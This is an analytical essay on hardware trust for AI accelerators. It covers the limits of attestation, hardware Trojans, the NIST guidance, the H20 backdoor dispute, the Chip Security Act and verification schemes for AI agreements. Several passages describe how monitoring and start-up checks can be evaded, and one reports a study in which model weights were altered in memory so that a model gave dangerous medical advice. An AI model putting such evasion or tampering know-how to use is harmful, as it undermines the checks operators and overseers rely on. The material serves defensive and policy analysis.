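Bayes' theorem shows how much an auditor learns from the result. Let T mean that the chip contains such a Trojan and E mean that it passes attestation. Then

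odds of T after the test = odds of T before the test × P(E | T) / P(E | no T)

If a chip with the Trojan is just as likely to pass as one without it, the fraction equals 1 and the odds stay the same. An auditor who put the chance of a Trojan at one in a thousand before the check should keep that estimate however many times the chip passes. A counterfeit with no valid key would almost never pass, so passing would be strong evidence that the chip isn't one.

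The check also relies on circuits in the chip under examination to hash the firmware and sign the report. If somebody had altered those circuits, the chip might report the approved measurement whatever firmware it was running. The cryptography shows that the report came from the holder of the private key, but not whether the report is true.

The reference isn't independent either. Nvidia designs the GPU, certifies its key, publishes the reference manifest and offers the service that checks the GPU against it. An operator who ran the check in-house would still need Nvidia's certificate and manifest. Relying on Nvidia is reasonable for checking whether a technician or distributor tampered with the firmware, but it doesn't help an auditor who is worried about Nvidia's own design or its foundry.

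Outside researchers have tried to find out how the GPU protections work. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), at IBM Research and Ohio State University, list proprietary components and undocumented functions among the obstacles. Any undocumented function in the hardware would count as a covert function.

Attestation cannot detect a rate trigger, or any other kind of hardware trigger, because the firmware it measures does not change when the trigger fires. Nvidia describes its check as typically happening once, at start-up, but running it daily or hourly would produce the same measurement.

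### Changes after the server has passed

Continuous monitoring is meant to catch what happens between checks. An operator can hash the firmware again, read the BMC's logs, track temperature and power, and look for unexpected network traffic. Operators usually compare the results with the server's own past behaviour, so a Trojan that was there from the beginning is already part of the baseline. Monitoring might still detect the payload when it acts, especially if it sends data over a network the operator monitors.

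The operator also has to take readings often enough. If a chip's temperature rises and falls once every five seconds, a monitor that reads it exactly every five seconds will show a constant temperature, because every reading falls at the same point in the cycle. A monitor needs more than two readings per cycle to follow a regular swing, and in practice several more to estimate how fast the temperature is changing.

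In October 2026, Eclypsium and Nvidia published a study of tampering that start-up checks don't catch. When a server loads a model, it puts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, into memory. A component with enough privileges can change them there after the normal verification has finished. The study calls the difference between the model the operator loaded and the one now running an "integrity gap" (quoted in International Business Times, *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure*, 2026).

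In one demonstration, the researchers altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking medical help. Eclypsium says such a change takes less than a minute and that users would not notice it, according to *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026).

The study behind CNN's headline *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) was about misuse of existing components, though the headline could suggest that somebody had altered a chip. *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) reports that the attacker first needed access to the BMC or to a data processing unit, a network card with its own processor, and that certain protections had to be off. Nvidia replied that strong controls on access to memory block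 this kind of attack. Eclypsium says such controls work only as well as the operator configures them.

Those two positions are compatible, and together they suggest a simple task for an auditor, which is to check that the memory protections are on and that nobody can switch them off unnoticed. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) concludes that the laboratories running large models need safeguards and that their business customers should exercise oversight. Operators could also periodically hash a model's weights in memory and compare the result with the original's hash. This would work for a finished model in use, because its weights stay fixed. During training the weights change at every step, so the auditor would have to recompute a sample of the work instead.

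Both companies have security products to sell. Eclypsium's main product continuously monitors this kind of hardware, and Nvidia has introduced its own security platform. The companies also have ties to each other. Eclypsium (2025) announced, ten months before the study appeared, that it had joined Nvidia's programme for start-ups. But the demonstration used Nvidia's equipment, so Nvidia had a reason not to exaggerate the danger. Kalaycı also reports that two independent hardware-security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and found them credible.

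A hardware Trojan could exploit the same gap, since its payload acts after the start-up checks have finished. But not all of the defences would work against it. Memory controls can stop a compromised network card from changing a GPU's data, but a Trojan inside the GPU would already be on the protected side.

Monitoring would be more convincing if one component could watch another. *NIST Publishes Hardware Security White Paper on Firmware-Based Monitoring* (2026) describes an April 2026 white paper on using the firmware of several components to monitor the traffic on their shared connections. The evidence about a component would then come partly from its neighbours, which is an improvement on attestation. The monitors could not see anything that stayed inside a single chip, and NIST presents the work as early research.

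### What official guidance asks for

The most relevant official guidance is NIST's SP 800-234, which covers the security of high-performance computing, including systems that train large AI models. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* announced the final version on 4 May 2026. In it, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) start from NIST's standard security measures for systems of moderate importance and adapt 60 measures to large computing clusters.

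Two measures in the standard set cover altered or fake hardware. SR-10 requires an organisation to inspect selected components for tampering at random, at regular intervals or when it has a reason to. SR-11 requires a policy for detecting counterfeit parts and keeping them out. Neither prescribes a method, so an operator could satisfy SR-10 by looking at circuit boards without examining the inside of any chip.

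The May 2025 draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, lists 12 supply-chain measures, including these two, and adds no special guidance for any of them. It leaves out two other measures from NIST's full catalogue, SR-4 on provenance and SR-9 on detecting tampering, though operators can still add them.

The draft usefully recommends restricting access to management systems and keeping their connections separate from those of ordinary users, which agrees with Nvidia's advice on BMCs. It gives the highest logging priority to management systems and the lowest to the computing nodes, which contain the GPUs, because detailed logs from thousands of nodes can slow the whole cluster. This makes sense for ordinary security, but it leaves an auditor with less information about the GPUs.

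PE-14 is the closest measure in the standard set for changing conditions. It requires operators to monitor the facility's temperature and humidity and keep them within acceptable levels. Like a threshold trigger, it is based on values, so an operator could comply fully without ever checking how the hardware behaves while the temperature is changing quickly.

US defence rules rely heavily on controlling who makes a chip. The Department of Defense's Instruction 5200.44, first issued in 2012, introduced a rule that chips designed specially for military use in important systems must come from suppliers the department has accredited as trusted. Accreditation covers a supplier's people, premises and procedures. It makes tampering less likely but does not test the finished chip. The rule does not apply to off-the-shelf GPUs. The 2012 instruction also called for testing custom and commercial hardware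 for vulnerabilities, but it did not specify a test for Trojans or for fast changes.

Newer policy is more specific about AI. Eclypsium's *Technical Blueprint Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* cites an executive order of 2 June 2026 that directs US defence and security agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of national security systems that host advanced AI. The company presents the order as a reason to buy its monitoring, which can check firmware and list components but cannot compare a GPU's circuits with their layout.

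## Can a chip maker prove that there is no hidden control?

Attestation and firmware checks mostly depend on trusting the chip's maker. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, was unwilling to trust Nvidia and summoned it to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a GPU it designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The US government had let Nvidia resume H20 sales about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

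### What each side offered as evidence

In a statement that TRT World quotes in English, the regulator gave two grounds for suspicion: US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed US experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips have "mature" technology for tracking and remote shutdown. The second claim could mean that the H20 contains such functions, or only that Nvidia knows how to build them. The regulator named no component, firmware version or test result to settle the question. It told Nvidia to explain itself and submit proof, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

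Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. Chinese commentators also treated the question as open. According to CTILS's *Experts* (2025), Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, discussed the next day what would happen "if Nvidia's chips really have backdoor risks".

Nvidia denied the allegation the same day, and then at more length in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Nvidia spends most of the post arguing that built-in controls are a bad idea. It also says that secure products need internal testing, independent validation and compliance with standards, but the post gives no test results and never mentions the H20 or any laboratory that had validated it.

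Neither side published anything an outsider could check. Chinese laboratories could obtain H20s, and one that found a backdoor could demonstrate it publicly. Sixteen months later, there is no public record of such a demonstration. This is only slight evidence against the allegation, because a government that found a weakness might prefer to keep it secret. Nvidia could not offer a comparable demonstration, because no single experiment can show that a backdoor is absent.

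Sales since then are weak evidence of who was right. In December 2025 President Trump decided to allow exports of the H200, a more powerful chip, to China, but Nvidia had sold none there by 24 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Nvidia later confirmed an order, after a few months of uncertainty from Beijing, according to Tom's Hardware's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China*. Beijing may have hesitated because it feared backdoors, or because it wanted to favour Chinese chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia hardware equivalent to as many as 1.5 million GPUs has reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. If that is roughly right, many Chinese buyers want these chips enough to accept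 whatever risk they see in them.

### Finding out where a chip is

The regulator was right that US politicians wanted chips to be tracked. Earlier in 2025, Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, wanted rules to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. He told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. According to Taipei Times (2025), the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios confirmed a few days after the summons that officials were discussing "software or physical changes you could make to the chips themselves".

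Tracking a chip doesn't require a satellite receiver. A server can send the chip a question and time the signed answer. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives after t seconds, the chip's distance from the server is at most

d = ct/2

where c is about 300,000 kilometres per second. An answer within 5 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 750 kilometres away. If somebody had moved it from Singapore to Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, a server in Singapore would have to wait at least 30 milliseconds. A slow answer proves much less, because ordinary network congestion also causes delay. The method also assumes that the private key is still inside the chip, since what it really locates is the key.

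Nvidia now offers software that uses this. It combines attestation data with network delays to estimate which country a GPU is in, starting with the Blackwell generation, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. Customers choose whether to install it, and the part that runs on their machines is open source. When it announced the software, Nvidia repeated that its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology". That is consistent with the product, because the estimate comes from software and a signing key. But the denial depends on what counts as hardware, and a buyer who worries about being located will not care much about that distinction.

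### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of verification for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to WTFVote's *Chip Security Act*.

The rewritten bill is less intrusive than its reputation suggests, because the government could carry it out without anyone changing a chip. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2025) published the previous summer would have required every covered chip to have a mechanism "that permits location verification". The March version accepts software, firmware or hardware mechanisms, and also physical measures such as periodic audits at the customer's site. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) likewise lists on-site audits, legal attestations (a company's signed assurances)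 and location trackers as possibilities.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) sets out the deadlines in the March text of the bill. The basic requirement would start up to one year after the act becomes law, compared with 180 days in the original bill. Officials would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and another two to require them, so those mechanisms might not arrive for four years. Rehman has no legal training, and quotes the bill for the one-year deadline and the final two-year period, but not for the two-year assessment, on which the four-year total depends.

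Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company could learn the date and return diverted chips before the inspectors arrive. If inspectors come unannounced on 12 randomly chosen days a year, a company that diverts chips for 30 days has about a 65% chance of being inspected while they are gone. If it knows the dates, it can choose 30 days with no inspection.

By December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed to add it to the annual defence bill, agreed on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The text of the defence bill came out on 8 December, and the House could vote on it within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The bill includes the act and two other export-control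 bills (The Business Times, 9 December 2026, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*). The final text may differ in detail from the version the committee approved in March.

None of this would answer the Chinese regulator's question. Location verification lets the US government check where a chip is, without showing the chip's owner what else is inside. The Congressional Budget Office expects the act to create work for about ten officials, who would write rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, but its list of tasks doesn't include searching chips for covert functions.

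### Who put it there?

People on both sides of this dispute use "backdoor" for several things that call for different evidence. A location check that the maker describes in public is a documented control. A shutdown command is a covert function if the designer leaves it out of the manual or a foundry employee adds it without the designer's knowledge.

| | Who knows about it | What could expose it | What would miss it |
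|---|---|---|---|
| Documented control | Everyone who reads the documentation | The documentation, then tests of whether the control does anything more | A search limited to undocumented parts |
| Covert function from the designer | Some of the designer's staff | The design code, a leak from an insider, or a test that happens to activate it | Comparing the chip with its layout |
| Covert function from the foundry | Someone at the foundry | Comparing the chip with its layout | A review of the design code |
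| Covert function in a purchased block | Someone at the block's seller | The block's design code | Comparing the chip with its layout |

The regulator suspected Nvidia, the H20's designer. If a Chinese laboratory had found that the chip matched Nvidia's layout, that would have been evidence only against tampering at the foundry, which nobody had alleged.

A denial also covers only what the company knows. Nvidia's management could sincerely deny that a chip has a hidden control and still be wrong, if a foundry employee or the seller of a purchased design block had added one. The company therefore has its own reason to inspect its chips, even if no customer asks.

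Documented controls are easier to examine because the auditor knows where to start. With Nvidia's fleet software, a customer can read the open-source program, record what it sends, and remove it to see whether the traffic stops. It is harder to show that the chip has no other way to do what the software does, because that requires ruling out covert functions.

### What a distrustful buyer would need

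To check a chip without trusting its maker, a buyer would have to follow it all the way from the design code to the delivered product:

1. The buyer gets the complete design code, including purchased blocks and firmware, and has enough time and expertise to understand it.
2. The buyer runs the same design tools with the same settings and obtains exactly the same layout. Otherwise, the maker could show one design and manufacture another.
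3. The buyer picks chips at random from its own deliveries, so that the maker can't supply specially prepared ones.
4. Laboratories that the buyer chooses compare those chips with the layout, preferably more than one laboratory and in different countries.
5. The buyer checks the boards and firmware of the servers that will actually run.

Each step covers a different part of the proof. If the buyer skips the second, for example, they can't know whether the chip matches the code, even if the code review and the microscope pictures are perfect.

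From 2010, the Chinese company Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff could examine its telecommunications equipment and source code for the UK authorities. The centre's oversight board reported in 2018 and 2019 that it could give only limited assurance. Among other problems, staff could not reliably show that the code they had read was the code used to build the software running in British networks. They did find many ordinary security flaws, which the authorities attributed to poor engineering, not interference by the Chinese state. Years of access to the source code helped uncover these flaws but did not settle whether a hidden function existed. Checking that a GPU matches its design would be harder still, because rebuilding a chip for comparison requires a foundry rather than just a computer.

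Chip makers have strong reasons to refuse such access. The design of a leading accelerator is among its maker's most valuable assets, and a rival could learn a great deal from the layout. Contracts for design blocks bought from other companies usually forbid the maker from sharing their code. The design tools are proprietary too, so a chip buyer would need licences from several more companies. Nvidia also faces US export controls, which cover technical information about advanced chips as well as the chips themselves, so it probably could not have given a Chinese laboratory the H20's full design.

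An honest company would also refuse to share its design, so a refusal is weak evidence of guilt. Partial disclosure may be more realistic. A maker could perhaps give a laboratory in a neutral country the kind of reduced layout files that Dorschel and colleagues used. The laboratory could then check the foundry's work, but the designer's honesty would have to be judged in some other way.

### Why a clean result leaves doubt

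An auditor can prove that a chip contains a covert function by demonstrating it once, but to prove that it contains none, the auditor has to rule out every possible covert function, including kinds nobody has thought of.

Suppose that an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a chip has a covert function, and that the tests would reveal such a function with probability d. After a clean result, the suspicion should fall to

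0.1(1 − d) / (1 − 0.1d)

If d is 90%, the remaining suspicion is about 1%. But the auditor can only measure d with functions planted in test chips. Suppose the tests catch 95% of the kinds of function they were designed to find, but half of the functions a designer might choose are of other kinds, which the tests miss. Then d is only 47.5%, and the suspicion falls to 5.5%. Even if repeated testing caught every function of the kinds the tests cover, the suspicion would only fall to 5.3%. It should be higher if the designer knows which tests the buyer uses, because the designer would then favour the kinds they miss.

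Rate triggers are one example of this problem. Tests that use only steady conditions cannot set them off. Tests that add fast changes can set off some of them, and if they find nothing, suspicion should fall. But these tests would still miss a function triggered by a secret 256-bit number, or by a quantity nobody thought to vary, so better rate tests strengthen an audit but cannot prove that a chip has no hidden control.

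Auditors can prove narrower claims. Formal verification can show that a design never sends a particular key to a particular output, whatever the inputs, and the result applies to the chip if the chip matches the design. Huang's infrared inspection of the Baochip-1x put a limit on how much undocumented memory the chip could hold. A claim such as "no more than a few dozen bytes of hidden memory" is weaker than "no backdoor", but someone who doesn't trust the maker can check it. Nvidia could make such claims about a GPU, though no current method has both the resolution and the speed to support them for the whole chip.

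### Should chips enforce rules at all?

Some researchers and politicians want chips that help enforce rules or report on compliance, an approach called hardware-enabled governance. A simple version reports where a chip is. More ambitious versions would limit how many chips can work together, or stop a chip from running without a current licence.

The immediate argument for location verification is that export controls on paper are failing. Senator Cotton's office calls export enforcement "notoriously challenging" and presents location verification as a modern way to counter smugglers' methods of concealment, though it concedes that no tool is foolproof. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told the Financial Times that the most powerful AI hardware should be at least as traceable as an Amazon parcel.

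Nvidia's main objection is that attackers could take over any built-in control. In the same post, it compares a GPU kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the Clipper chip of 1993, which encrypted communications but let the US government obtain the keys. Researchers did find serious flaws in the chip, as Nvidia says, but the best-known one, which Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while evading the government's access. This is good evidence that a mandated control can be ineffective, but it isn't an example of outsiders taking one over.

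Two other examples support Nvidia's case better. Quarkslab found that one secret key opened every access card built on a particular chip. Attackers already exploit flaws in baseboard management controllers to control servers remotely. A GPU kill switch with a shared key would be a far more attractive target than those cards or controllers.

The objection is much stronger against some controls than others. If someone corrupts a location report, a government receives a false location, but if someone takes over a shutdown command, a hospital or an entire data centre may lose its computers. Foster's plans include the second kind of control. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster intends to propose that advanced GPUs need a licence to operate, and a system would verify the licence before the chip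 could connect.

The two sides also disagree about whether the technology works. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) calls the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, yet Foster says that its representatives privately replied "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment on the account. Nvidia's own software makes the account plausible for a basic location check on a cooperative customer. But the software is optional and a smuggler would not install it, so it is not evidence that a check would work against an owner who wants to defeat it. CCIA and other industry groups ask Congress to have such mechanisms evaluated with NIST before requiring them. This request is sensible for anything built into a chip, but there is less reason to apply it to warehouse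 inspections.

A further objection, made in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, is that compulsory tracking would reduce trust abroad by creating the impression of growing US government control over American AI technology. The H20 dispute supports this, because the Chinese regulator cited the lawmakers' proposals as a reason for suspicion before any of them had become law. It also suggests that rejecting the proposals would not remove the suspicion. Buyers would still know that a government wants a control and that the maker could build one, and the maker's denial would still be hard to verify.

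*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a separate processor that monitors how an accelerator is used and checks that it follows agreed rules. The processor's design would be fully open source so that anyone could audit it, and a tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both it and the accelerator. Nvidia wrote in its post that there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor, but a published mechanism is not secret. However, an open design can still have a single point of failure, such as one master key on which its security depends.

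Dividing the key between two governments helps, but each can still act alone in some way. If a chip needs both signatures to keep running, either government can shut it down by withholding its signature, and if one signature is enough, either can release its own chips from the rules. A scheme that needs, say, three signatures out of five avoids giving any single party these powers, provided that the other signatories are really independent, which no cryptographic method can guarantee.

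### Hardware that both sides could trust

The same difficulty would arise in an agreement between countries to limit AI development. Each side would want evidence that the other was complying, and neither would accept a report from chips its rival controlled.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early scheme for inspecting training runs. Firmware on the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in memory, and the operator would keep enough information about each training run to show inspectors how it produced that snapshot. The scheme would also track the supply of chips, so that no country could build up a large untracked stock. Rehman writes that the Chip Security Act would allow, but not require, the US government to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip, and that those records could later help to verify a treaty.

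Inspectors could check such evidence by repeating part of the training, as described earlier for AI clusters, but they would need hardware that both they and the operator trust. The operator would not want to put the model on a rival's computers, which might leak it, and the inspectors would not believe results from the operator's own computers, which might not calculate correctly. The shared hardware could be a small fraction of the size of the cluster, since the inspectors would repeat only a sample of the work.

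*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, to avoid relying on any single mechanism. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, including whistleblower programmes. If three independent layers each had a 30% chance of missing a violation, the chance that all three would miss it would be 2.7%. The layers that depend on people are especially valuable against hidden hardware functions, because an engineer who helped build one can reveal it without knowing how to find it with a microscope. Baker and colleagues stress that much of the technology still has to be built and tested.

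Separate devices may also be easier for rivals to trust. Two rivals are unlikely to agree that an 800-square-millimetre GPU contains nothing hidden, but they might agree about a small chip made in an old process from a design they had written together. They could check the manufactured copies with a method from nuclear arms control. One country makes n identical devices, and the other picks one at random for use and takes the rest apart. If the maker altered two or more devices, the other country will take apart at least one of them. If it altered exactly one, that device escapes inspection with probability 1/n, or 5% with 20 devices. This assumes that the inspectors recognise an altered device when they see one. The inspecting country never handles the device that goes into service, so it cannot add anything of its own.

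A trusted device can verify only what it can observe. If all of an accelerator's data passed through the device, it could record or limit that data without anyone having to trust the accelerator. But a hidden radio transmitter or a second cable would bypass the device, so inspectors would still have to examine the board and the building.

Tamper protection makes this harder. An enclosure that prevents the owner from disabling a monitor also prevents the owner from looking inside to see what it does. The two sides would therefore have to inspect devices before sealing them, and rely on random selection to show that the sealed devices are the same as the inspected ones. After that, both sides would have to trust the seals until they next agreed to open a device.
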